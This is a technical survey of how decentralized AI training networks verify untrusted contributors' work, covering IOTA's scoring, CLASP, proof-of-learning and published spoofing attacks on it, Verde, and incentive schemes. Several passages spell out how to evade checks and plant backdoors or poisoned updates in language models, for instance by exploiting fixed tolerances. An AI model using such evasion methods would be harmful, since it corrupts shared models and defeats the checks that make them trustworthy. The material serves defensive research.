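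Miners do not know when a validator is tracking them, and they earn only while one is. A miner that fakes half its work at random can expect to fail half its checks and lose half its pay. Faking therefore saves money only if honest mining costs more than it earns. Saboteurs are willing to lose the reward, so this penalty does not deter them.

The main weakness was slow checking. At launch, Macrocosmos said checking one miner could take up to an hour. At that rate, a single validator would need about two days to check 50 miners once. If scores lasted ten hours, most of those miners would have no valid score at any given moment, however well they worked.

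### No room to innovate, and a lot of trust in the orchestrator

Like TOPLOC, this check fails a miner that departs from the prescribed procedure, even to use a better optimizer. The IOTA paper acknowledges that its design "does not give power to the miner to innovate algorithmically". Miners could still earn more by processing passages faster.

Macrocosmos has since invited outsiders to improve the system in a separate contest, the *IOTA Simulator Competition*, where entrants write code that routes activations through a simulated network. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos co-founder Steffen Cruz credits miners on another Bittensor subnet with helping to develop the routing method that IOTA later used. The company can test such code before using it, which would not be possible if each miner changed its own program mid-run.

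Participants must place a great deal of trust in the orchestrator. It assigns layers, starts each round of averaging and keeps secrets that the checks depend on. If it told a favoured miner when a validator was watching, that miner could fake its work the rest of the time. It also combines the validators' scores into one list, which they all download and submit to the blockchain. The validators will therefore agree even if the list is wrong, though Macrocosmos presents their agreement as an advantage.

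### The Shapley value

Paying for each backward pass treats every pass as equally useful. Lloyd Shapley proposed a more principled way to divide credit in 1953. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining when participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose machine A holds the first half of a model, and B and C each hold a copy of the second half. A and B together can lower the loss by 0.006 in a round, and so can A and C. All three together lower it by 0.009. Without A, no text enters the model, so B and C achieve nothing. In thousandths of a point of loss:

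| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

The averages add up to 9, the whole improvement. Removing each machine in turn would not divide the credit properly, because the improvement falls by 9 without A, by 3 without B and by 3 without C, which adds up to 15.

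A gets the most credit because no other machine holds the first half of the model. If another machine also held it, A's share would fall even if A did the same amount of work. Paying by Shapley value would therefore attract machines to layers that few others hold, but it could seem unfair to people whose machines hold layers that many others also hold.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical as machines are added. Twenty-five machines can form about 34 million different groups, and measuring what each group can do requires training with only those machines.

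### CLASP: judging machines by their routes

CLASP, short for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways, is a much cheaper substitute that the IOTA paper describes as inspired by Shapley values. The orchestrator sends samples of text along random routes and records each route and its loss. A validator then calculates the average loss for each miner *i*:

$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{k \in S_i} \ell_k$$

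Here *Sᵢ* is the set of samples that passed through miner *i*, and *ℓₖ* is the loss on sample *k*. A miner whose average is unusually high is probably damaging the samples it handles.

The paper tests this in a simulation with five layers and five miners in each. Honest routes have an average loss of 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a bad miner raises both by 10%. The bad miners stood out clearly. Honest miners in the same layers also looked better than honest miners elsewhere, and a case with one bad miner shows why:

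- All the bad miner's routes contain the damage, so its average is 4.95.
- Miners in other layers share a route with it one time in five, so they average 4.59.
- The four honest miners in its own layer never share a route with it, so they average 4.50.

The simulation contains no language model, and the 10% penalty is an assumption. According to the paper, real damage should be larger. That may be true of crude cheating, but a careful attacker could aim to do less damage. If a bad miner raised the loss by only 0.1%, each miner would need about 28,000 measurements before the gap between the bad miner and those in other layers was three times the typical error.

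CLASP also has blind spots that more data would not remove. If all five miners in a layer were equally bad, every route would contain one of them and all 25 averages would be the same. A miner could also process text correctly but send back false gradients, which would later damage the weights of honest miners in earlier layers. Because miners in the last layer calculate the loss, they could report a false one. The paper suggests that they submit part of their output so validators can recalculate the loss.

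Even with perfect measurements, CLASP would be better at catching cheats than at dividing pay. Honest miners in the same layer have nearly the same weights, so their average losses are nearly the same however many passages they process. To pay miners for the amount of work they do, the network would still have to count the passages each one processes.

Macrocosmos left CLASP out of IOTA's first release.

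### Two miners for every average

Miners in the same group of layers regularly average their weights, which gives them another chance to cheat. Pluralis avoided this in Agora by doing the averaging on its own machines. IOTA instead has two miners calculate each part of the average, using a variant of butterfly all-reduce.

The orchestrator divides the weights into as many pieces, or shards, as there are pairs of miners, and secretly assigns one shard to each pair. With three miners, one shard goes to miners 1 and 2, another to miners 1 and 3, and the third to miners 2 and 3. Each member of a pair downloads all the miners' versions of the pair's shard, averages them and uploads the result, which should match the other member's.

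The overall pattern of mismatches can show which miners are wrong, even though a single mismatch cannot. With 50 miners there are 1,225 shards, one for each pair of miners. The IOTA paper illustrates a case with ten deceptive miners. If they cheat independently, each disagrees with all 49 others, while an honest miner disagrees with only ten.

Miners could still collude even though their shard assignments are secret. The paper says secrecy prevents this because each miner knows only its own shards, but two miners could tell each other which shards they have, find the one they share and upload the same false average. Someone who owned both accounts would already know both assignments. Ten colluding miners out of 50 share 45 shards, so they could corrupt 3.7% of the layer's weights without any mismatch. A validator could catch them by averaging some shards itself, which takes far less computation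 than repeating the training.

Duplication also protects against crashes, since a shard is lost only if both its miners fail. With 50 miners, five failures would lose about 0.8% of the weights. The paper estimates that training can tolerate failures of up to 35%. Duplication uses about a third more traffic than having one miner average each shard.

Matching averages prove only that the miners did the arithmetic correctly. If a miner uploads badly trained weights, both members of each pair will include them, and their averages will still match.

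### IOTA since its launch

IOTA opened to the public with plans to train a model of 15 billion weights. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks. The team switched to a test model a tenth of that size and ran more than 700 experiments on it between August 2025 and April 2026. These experiments were meant to improve the system rather than produce a useful model.

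Orion-100B followed in 2026, with 100 billion weights split into 16 stages. It ran on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres for about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as INTELLECT-1, a model a tenth the size. The run showed that the pipeline worked at that scale, but not that it could withstand cheating, and Cruz lists admitting untrusted contributors as future work. A separate project, Train at Home, accepts machines from the public, though Cruz says it needs more work to reach acceptable speed and results.

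CLASP seems never to have become the basis for miners' pay. Macrocosmos promised at launch to add it "soon", but its undated guide to miners' pay, *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, describes a different system and does not mention CLASP. Under that system, validators check each miner's forward activations for consistency over time, agreement with other miners on the same layer, the expected statistical shape and signs of faked work. A miner's pay depends on its share of all scores in the run over roughly the past day.

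These checks suit a large network better than repeating an hour of work per miner, but they only test whether activations look normal, which is weaker evidence than reproducing the same result. If one owner controlled most of the miners on a layer, the honest miners might look abnormal. Scores also no longer count backward passes, so a miner that skimped on gradients would lose nothing under the published formula. The operator can also adjust any miner's earnings with a personal multiplier, remove a miner immediately, or set a run to expel the lowest scorers in every round, even if all of them are honest.

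Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis describe in more detail a similar approach that also covers gradients. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep a running average of normal activations and gradients and measure how far each machine's output is from it. Suppose the middle half of honest distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0. Under the usual rule, a verifier flags any distance more than 1.5 times the width of that range from the median. The width is 0.2, so it flags distances below 0.7 or above 1.3. The lower limit matters because a machine could skip the work and send something close to the running average, which would make its distance suspiciously small.

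When a verifier flags a machine, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they do not flag honest machines for the same error. A machine is banned after five minor violations, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. In tests with up to 176 machines and models of up to 4 billion weights, Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90%, which require a detector to catch most cheats and flag few honest machines. Most attacks that escaped detection were weak and did little harm to the loss. The method assumes that the operator runs the first and last stages, that fewer than half the machines in any stage are malicious, and that only honest machines take part while the verifiers learn what is normal.

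Macrocosmos now also markets IOTA to companies that want to train their own models. If auditing is switched on for a run, Macrocosmos' *Auditor Payout System* lets the public see why the company chose each rented GPU and what it paid. Cloud providers charge by the hour, so nobody needs to work out how much each rented machine contributed before paying for it.

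## Proof-of-learning and the spoofing attacks on it

IOTA's first validators checked a miner's work by repeating it while the miner was still training. If the miner kept a detailed log, someone could instead check the work afterwards and repeat only part of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this. A proof-of-learning is a log of checkpoints and data that the party that trained a model, called the prover, offers as evidence that it trained the model step by step. A verifier picks parts of the log and reruns the training recorded there.

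Jia and colleagues intended the log for two uses. A model's owner could produce it if a thief claimed the model as their own. A network could also require logs from the machines that train for it, to catch any that return wrong results. Researchers who later attacked the scheme focused on theft, so not all their results apply to open training networks.

### What the log contains and how a verifier checks it

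The prover trains as usual and records:

- the model's weights, once every *k* steps;
- the data used in each step, listed by position in the dataset;
- a signature, or fingerprint, of that data;
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the optimizer.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a time stamp, which stops anyone from copying the log and claiming to have had it first. The training data can stay private until the verifier asks for it.

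The verifier then works through the log:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, a statistical test shows whether each layer looks random. If training began from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved in each interval of *k* steps and ranks the intervals in each epoch, which here means one pass through the training data.
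3. For each of the *Q* largest moves, it compares the data with the signatures, loads the checkpoint at the start of the interval and repeats the *k* steps.
4. It measures the distance between its own weights and the next checkpoint in the log. If any distance exceeds the tolerance, δ, it rejects the log.

The test in step 1 detects even brief training. Jia and colleagues found that the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps. A thief therefore can't pass off trained weights as a lucky random initialization.

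Checking only the largest moves saves a lot of work. With 390 steps per epoch, *k* = 10 and *Q* = 1, the verifier repeats 10 steps in every 390, or 2.6%. But language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so one check per epoch could mean one check in the whole run. To check more often, a verifier would have to divide the run into shorter stretches.

### Where to set the tolerance

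As in TOPLOC, the tolerance has to allow for rounding differences. Jia and colleagues place it between two distances:

$$\max_t \, \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

Here ε_repr(*t*) is the distance between a logged checkpoint and an honest rerun of the interval that starts at step *t*. The upper limit, *d*_ref, is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data, with different random initializations and data orders.

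The rounding differences build up quickly. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of ResNet-20's training on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, the error was about 0.1% of *d*_ref. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same start, with the data in the same order, the error was 95%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to check short intervals one by one.

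The formula allows a wide range of tolerances. Any value in that range accepts honest work, but higher values make cheating easier.

### A security claim without a proof

A spoof is a false proof that passes verification and takes less computation to produce than honest training. Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training. A thief who has only the finished weights could try to reconstruct the earlier weights by working backwards one step at a time. Each backward step requires at least one gradient, so it takes as much computation as a forward step. Larger backward steps would save computation, but in tests on a small classifier they soon produced errors too large to pass verification.

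Jia and colleagues knew of no way to prove this and presented it as a conjecture. Their experiments also covered only the kinds of spoof they had thought of.

Checking the largest moves guards against one of these attacks. A thief could train a new model briefly, jump to the stolen weights and train honestly from there, leaving only one false step in the log. A verifier that checked one random step per epoch would have about a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But the jump is about as long as *d*_ref, far longer than any honest step, so a verifier that starts with the largest moves finds it immediately.

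Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a prover who knows *Q* can exploit the rule by making *Q* genuine but unusually large updates, which will take up all the checks. They suggested raising *Q*, adding some random checks or testing the model's accuracy at intervals.

### How false logs passed

Later work disproved the security claim. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) that a verifier that tolerates noise can accept a false log if the prover can alter the data. The prover can adjust the data to fit the log, with changes to the images too small to see.

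They tested two versions of this attack on image classifiers, with checkpoints 100 steps apart. The false logs had far fewer steps than the honest ones, but each step took more work. With fewer steps than the ranges in the table, the errors were too large to pass, and with more steps, cheating took longer than training.

| Model and data | Steps in the honest log | Steps in a successful false log, first version | Second version |
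|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each false step in the first version. A false log of 1,000 steps would take 31,000, about 40% of the 78,000 needed for honest training. Cheating was faster even when the cheat used the slowest of four chips and the honest prover used the fastest.

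These results assume the verifier has not seen the data beforehand. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on data it shares with a second hospital, which then claims the model as its own. An outside verifier would not know which hospital had altered the data unless it could simply compare the data with its own copy.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) re-examined both the scheme and the attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The eight authors include all seven of the scheme's designers, who thus withdrew their earlier claim, but the group also found that the published attacks were weaker than they looked.

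Zhang and colleagues also described a simpler attack, in which altered data produce a single jump to the stolen model. In their test, its errors were about eight times those of an honest log, and Fang and colleagues could not make it work. They suggest it failed because a CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000, so altering pictures can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates.

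The successful attacks used 100-step intervals and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 10% of *d*_ref. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the attack they tried failed. The verifier chooses these values, so it could have chosen stricter ones. Fang and colleagues also timed the published code and estimated that each false step takes much more computation. By these figures, a 1,000-step log of the first version would take more computation than honest training, which conflicts with the savings in running time that Zhang and colleagues measured.

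Fang and colleagues then found two attacks that need less compute and do not depend on long intervals. One exploits the fixed tolerance, which stays the same however far the weights move. For example, an honest interval might move them by 0.050, and a rerun might end 0.004 away, within a tolerance of 0.008. If a log records a move of 0.001 and the rerun moves the weights 0.001 in the opposite direction, the results are only 0.002 apart, so the log still passes. False logs made of such moves passed even when the verifier checked every interval. Forging each interval took less compute than one forward pass (running data through the model once), compared with about 300 forward passes for 100 steps of honest training.

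The other attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking only the *Q* largest updates in each epoch. In tests with *Q* = 5, the prover kept the five largest updates in each epoch genuine, so the verifier never checked the false ones.

Each weakness has a partial remedy. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \, \min\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

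Here *g* is the update in the log and *g′* is the verifier's. In their tests, α = 1 was enough to reject the known spoofs, and five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed. This threshold is loose, though, because the two updates can point almost 60 degrees apart and still pass. A verifier would want a smaller α, but noise limits how small it can be.

The remedy for a predictable rule is to choose at random, after the prover has committed to the log. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, do this with random numbers that don't exist until the prover has published a fingerprint of the checkpoints. If a share *s* of the intervals is false and the verifier checks *m* of them, it catches the prover with a probability of at least:

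$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

If half the intervals are false, a verifier that checks five at random catches the prover 97% of the time. If only one in 390 is false, it catches the prover about 1.3% of the time. A verifier could therefore combine random checks, which work well against wholesale faking, with checks of the largest moves, which work well against a single jump.

### Does a secure scheme need new theory?

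Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove this kind of scheme secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. They base this on three premises that such a proof would need.

**Reproducibility.** An honest rerun must fall within a known distance of the logged result. Fang and colleagues prove that for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. But to calculate that tolerance, a verifier would need an exact model of the noise from every chip and program at every stage of training. In practice, a verifier can measure the noise, as Prime Intellect did for TOPLOC, and set a tolerance that rarely rejects honest work. Such measurements do not rule out a dishonest result that also falls within the tolerance.

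**Representativeness.** A verifier must be able to check a smaller set of updates in place of the whole log, so any false update in the log must imply a false one in the set. Nobody knows how to find such a set, and the largest updates clearly do not form one. But a verifier needs the set only to be certain that the log is sound. A network that pays peers over many rounds can rely on random checks and penalties, as INTELLECT-2 did, though these do little against a saboteur who needs only one bad round.

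Proof-of-learning relies on the premise that producing a valid log takes as much computation as training, even for someone who already has the finished weights. Fang and colleagues tie this to the unsolved question of whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a training path to them. They tried reordering the data, inventing data and manipulating the optimizer, but none of these reached the stolen weights with less computation than training. In one test, they took a separately initialized model and tried a step on each training image in turn, and no step brought it closer to the stolen model. These results support the premise for small image classifiers, though a better method may exist.

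The argument shows why no proof of security exists, but it doesn't show that every version of the scheme can be broken. The difficulties with reproducibility and representativeness also come from noise and from checking only part of the log. A verifier that repeated every step with exactly reproducible arithmetic would avoid both difficulties, but it would need much more computation.

### Checking a peer during a run

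In an ownership dispute, the prover supplies the data, the settings and the whole path, and knows which weights the path has to reach. A peer in an open run has much less freedom, because the network provides the starting weights, can assign the text and can fix the learning rate. This changes what each weakness allows:

| Weakness | In an ownership claim | For a peer in a run |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can alter the data | A false log can pass if the verifier has not seen the data | The attack fails if the validator compares the data with the assigned text |
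| The tolerance is fixed | A log of tiny moves can pass | A peer that does no work can pass when honest updates are very small |
| The verifier checks the largest moves | Genuine large updates can hide false ones | The same is possible within a round if the peer controls its settings; random choice after the upload prevents it |
| The cheat already has the result | A thief has the finished weights | Nobody has the finished model yet, but a peer may have another peer's upload |

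The fixed tolerance becomes a problem late in training, when the learning rate is low. If 30 honest steps move the weights by only 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.008, a peer can return the starting weights unchanged and pass. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the peer's update would reject this, because the tolerance for an update of length zero would be zero.

Proof-of-learning makes copying harder. Peer B, from the earlier example, would need a log of training on its own text that starts at the shared weights and ends at peer A's result. Rerunning the training on that text would produce a different result, so the check would fail as long as two honest peers' updates differ by more than the tolerance.

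These advantages disappear if peers can choose their own methods. Templar-1B let peers change the training script and add other text. Peers could record such changes in a log, but a peer that chooses its own data and learning rate regains much of the freedom that made the published attacks possible.

If peers keep AdamW's running averages from one round to the next, each peer has its own. These averages affect every step, so a validator needs them to rerun a round, but the network doesn't provide them. If a peer supplies false averages, the rerun will exactly reproduce the false result. Peers could publish a fingerprint of the averages at the end of each round and start the next round from the same ones. This would let a validator check that the averages carried over unchanged, but they are reliable only if the peer ran the earlier rounds honestly.

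### How large a log would be for 72 billion weights

The log's size is the number of checkpoints times the size of each. At 16 bits per weight, one checkpoint of a 72-billion-weight model takes 144 gigabytes. In each round of Covenant-72B, about 17 selected peers trained on roughly 11.8 million tokens each. At that rate, a run of one trillion tokens would take about 5,000 rounds.

| What the log contains | Size over 5,000 rounds |
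|---|---|
| Shared weights, once per round | 720 terabytes |
| One peer's weights after each of its 30 steps per round | 21.6 petabytes |
| One peer's weights and AdamW averages, once per round | 3.6 petabytes |

The last row assumes that the peer stores the two averages at 32 bits, which adds 576 gigabytes to each checkpoint. In a run like Covenant-72B, the validator would also need any error feedback carried over from earlier rounds.

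Nobody would have to store all of this. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the prover publishes one short fingerprint per epoch, keeps the intervals that the verifier draws and deletes the rest. In their tests, on models with at most 500,000 weights, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A peer could do the same after every round.

Sending the data is harder. At 110 megabits per second, 144 gigabytes takes almost three hours to upload, and 720 gigabytes takes more than 14. Rounds in Covenant-72B lasted about 21 minutes, so the network would have merged updates from about 40 more rounds before the validator received the larger file. The network could still punish a dishonest peer after such a check, but the peer's update would already be in the model.

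The repeated training itself would add only about 4% to the computation. About 24 peers submitted updates in each round, so rerunning one peer's training each round would take one more server with eight B200 chips.

### Tests and repairs on language models

Two papers from 2023 adapted proof-of-learning to large models and to outside inspectors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed rerunning segments of large training runs to check that developers had followed agreed rules. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. They also used models' tendency to briefly fit recent training data especially well to help show whether a given passage was used. They reported catching every known attack on proof-of-learning.

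*PoTS* (2025) looks for hidden backdoors in language models by comparing the trainer's weights with an auditor's at the same step. It sets its threshold by measuring how much the auditor's own randomized runs differ.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant test for open networks. It studies outsourced post-training, in which a model's owner fixes the data, starting weights and settings, and an untrusted firm does the training. The firm has about as little freedom as a network peer that must train on assigned text, but Su and colleagues still got attacks past proof-of-learning, even with a checkpoint after every step. The attacks changed chosen predictions and barely affected ordinary benchmark scores. They also got past the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

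Short intervals did not help because proof-of-learning reduces the differences between two sets of weights to a single distance. Suppose honest noise shifts each of a million weights by 0.001. The distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, is 1.0. If a cheat also shifts 100 chosen weights by 0.05 each, 50 times the noise, the distance rises only to about 1.12, which a tolerance with even a modest margin would accept.

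Su and colleagues instead compare gradients and look at several percentiles of the differences, so that a change concentrated in a few places stands out. In their tests on language, image and diffusion models, no attack passed, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. On the language model Qwen3, this spacing cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving every step, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. With fixed training settings, the system rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals across ten kinds of GPU.

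The method assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest and that trainers put down a deposit they can lose. It also excludes attacks on the optimizer's stored values, the part of the starting state that a peer would supply itself. Pretraining may be harder to check because Su and colleagues found that differences arising without cheating are usually largest early in training.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shrink the log by replacing the stored checkpoints with a small sketch of the weights at every step. The sketch is designed so that only a change to many weights can escape detection. Their system also replays a random 1% of steps while training continues. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two GPUs, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

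At that rate of replay, 100 altered steps would go undetected 37% of the time, and 500 less than 1% of the time, if replay were the only check. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the full system almost always detected data tampering when there was enough of it to poison a model.

Liu and Sharma's fast, practical version depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine, disguised so that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. Pluralis's check on its client has a similar weakness. Liu and Sharma also describe a cryptographic alternative that would not require trusting such a program, but they did not use it in the fast version.

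Statistical checks take less compute than any rerun, but they do not replace it. When Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by replaying genuine gradient statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish them from honest runs, and only rerunning segments exposed them. Their models were small and were not language models, but the result is a warning for networks like IOTA, which now check mainly whether miners' activations look normal.

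Cryptography could in principle prove every training step without rerunning it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models). Its method instead proves how well the finished model does on chosen text, so the computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps. For a peer's update, such a proof would confirm a loss score like Gauntlet's but would not show whether the peer had done the training.

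## Stricter ways to verify that training was done

Most spoofs of proof-of-learning exploited the tolerance for hardware noise or the rule of checking only the largest weight changes. Researchers have since tried to make training exactly repeatable, to make cheating unprofitable, to prove mathematically that the computation was done correctly, or to run it on chips that their owner can't tamper with. These methods all check whether a peer followed a specification, which consists of the starting weights, the text, the settings and the procedure. They don't check whether the specification was a good one.

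### Two trainers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, give the same job to at least two trainers. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to build a machine-learning network out of many untrusted GPUs. If the trainers' results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training. Two trainers that start from the same weights and finish with different ones must have diverged at some particular step, so the referee only has to find it. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps:

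1. Each trainer sends the referee a fingerprint of its weights and optimizer state for every 400th step. The fingerprints match at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both trainers rerun those 400 steps with a fingerprint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 with a fingerprint at every step. This identifies the step where they diverged.
3. Both list every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
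4. If the entries name different operations, the referee consults the model's specification. If the inputs differ, it traces them back to something both trainers have already accepted. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes that one operation.

One operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the referee can be a client with a modest computer. Each trainer repeats about 5% of its work during a dispute. Fingerprinting every step from the start would avoid the repetition, but it is slow for large models. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per fingerprint for a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, fingerprinting a 72-billion-weight model would take over two minutes, about three times as long as a training step in Covenant-72B.

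Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest, whereas a majority vote works only if most of them are. But no dispute arises if all the trainers submit the same false result, which one owner with several identities could arrange. If an owner held 30% of the identities in a network that picked two trainers at random, it would control both about 9% of the time.

### Why the arithmetic must match exactly

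A fingerprint changes completely if a single bit of the weights changes, so the referee can't allow for small differences. Honest trainers with different GPUs would therefore get fingerprints that don't match, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently.

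Every number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. Verde's software library, RepOps, always adds the products within each sum in the same order, but it lets the GPU work on many sums at once, since they don't affect one another. Functions such as exponentials also have to round identically on every chip. Gensyn's tool for running finished models uses correctly rounded versions of key functions, according to Ortega, Decker and Boneville.

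Fixing the order leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity idle. In Arun and colleagues' tests, training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. With two trainers, the whole job would therefore use 3.3 times the usual GPU time on A100s and 9.5 times on T4s.

These slowdowns are relative to ordinary training at 32-bit precision. Developers usually pretrain language models mostly at 16 bits, which is faster, so the slowdown in practice would be larger. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU, while each peer in Covenant-72B needed eight. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work across several GPUs but had not yet built that.

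Making training repeatable slows it down much less if everyone has the same chip. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. A network could benefit from this by admitting only one type of GPU, but would exclude everyone who owned another. Covenant-72B would have lost little by such a rule, because its peers were already expected to have B200s.

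### Logging how numbers were rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that lets GPUs add numbers in any order and deals with the differences afterwards. The method is optimistic because the client accepts the trained model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the training and, if the weights differ, searches for the first disputed step much as Verde's referee does.

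The trainer computes at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs mostly affect the extra digits, so rounding removes them, but occasionally two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs "down" for that number, and the auditor rounds the same way. For numbers safely away from a boundary, the trainer logs that the auditor should round as usual.

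With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. A dishonest trainer could falsify some rounding decisions, but the auditor copies the trainer's decisions only for numbers near a rounding boundary. For GPT-2, this was about 21 numbers per step out of many millions, so the trainer would have little room to steer the model.

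The size of the log could become a problem in large-scale pretraining. For GPT-2, the log took as little as 18 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights. But the log grows with the amount of text, and each step processed only 512 tokens, so it took about 35 kilobytes per token. A peer in Covenant-72B trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round. Even at GPT-2's rate, its log would take up over 400 gigabytes per round, almost three times as much as the model's weights. The real log would be larger still, because a larger model computes more numbers for each token.

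### Making cheating unprofitable

A network that pays its peers may not need to catch every cheat. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, aim for a weaker property, which they call incentive security: a trainer that cares only about money should earn the most by being honest. Their basic scheme works as follows:

1. The network derives a random seed from the latest block of a blockchain and the trainer's identity. The seed fixes the order of the training data, so the trainer can't submit a run that it prepared earlier or copied from someone else.
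2. The trainer divides the run into stages and publishes a fingerprint of the weights after each one.
3. A verifier then picks some stages at random, and the trainer sends the weights from before and after each of them.
4. The verifier repeats these stages with the same seed and rejects the whole run if any result differs.

A shared seed doesn't remove rounding differences between chips. Zhao and colleagues propose handling these with high precision and a tolerance too small to exploit, so their scheme also works best with repeatable arithmetic.

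If a fraction *f* of the stages is fake and the verifier checks 50, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰, the same formula as for random checks of a proof-of-learning log. The table shows the results for a trainer whose reward is twice the cost of honest training, the ratio that Zhao and colleagues used in their tests. Costs and profits are in multiples of the cost of honest training. Faked stages cost nothing, and a trainer that is caught gets no reward but pays no further penalty.

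| Stages faked out of 1,000 | Chance of being caught | Cost of the honest stages | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.990 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.950 | −0.80 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Faking ten stages usually succeeds, but it saves only 1% of the cost and puts the whole reward at risk. The incentive to train honestly depends on this all-or-nothing payment. A network that paid after every round would have less to withhold and might need to require a deposit.

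These probabilities assume an honest verifier. To keep verifiers from skipping their checks, Zhao and colleagues have the trainer secretly mark some stages, and verifiers are paid for finding them. This lets a cheating trainer pass off a faked stage as a marked one about half the time, which lowers the chance of detection to 72% if 5% of stages are faked and to 22% if 1% are. Cheating still earns the trainer less than honest work in the example.

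In tests on small image classifiers, each verifier checked 50 of the 1,000 training stages, which took 6.1% of the time needed for training. The figure is above 5% because verifiers sometimes had to try a second seed on the marked stages. Five verifiers checked each run, so together they used about 30% as much computing time as the trainer.

None of this deters a saboteur who does not care about pay. If someone can plant a backdoor by tampering with ten stages, the attempt has a 61% chance of getting past an honest verifier that checks 50 stages, and a 78% chance under the version with marked stages. If it fails, the attacker loses the reward but can try again under another identity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may profit from a wrong model in other ways, and suggest also checking for anomalies in the training.

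### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. The verifier doesn't need a second trainer or a powerful computer. Checking such a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

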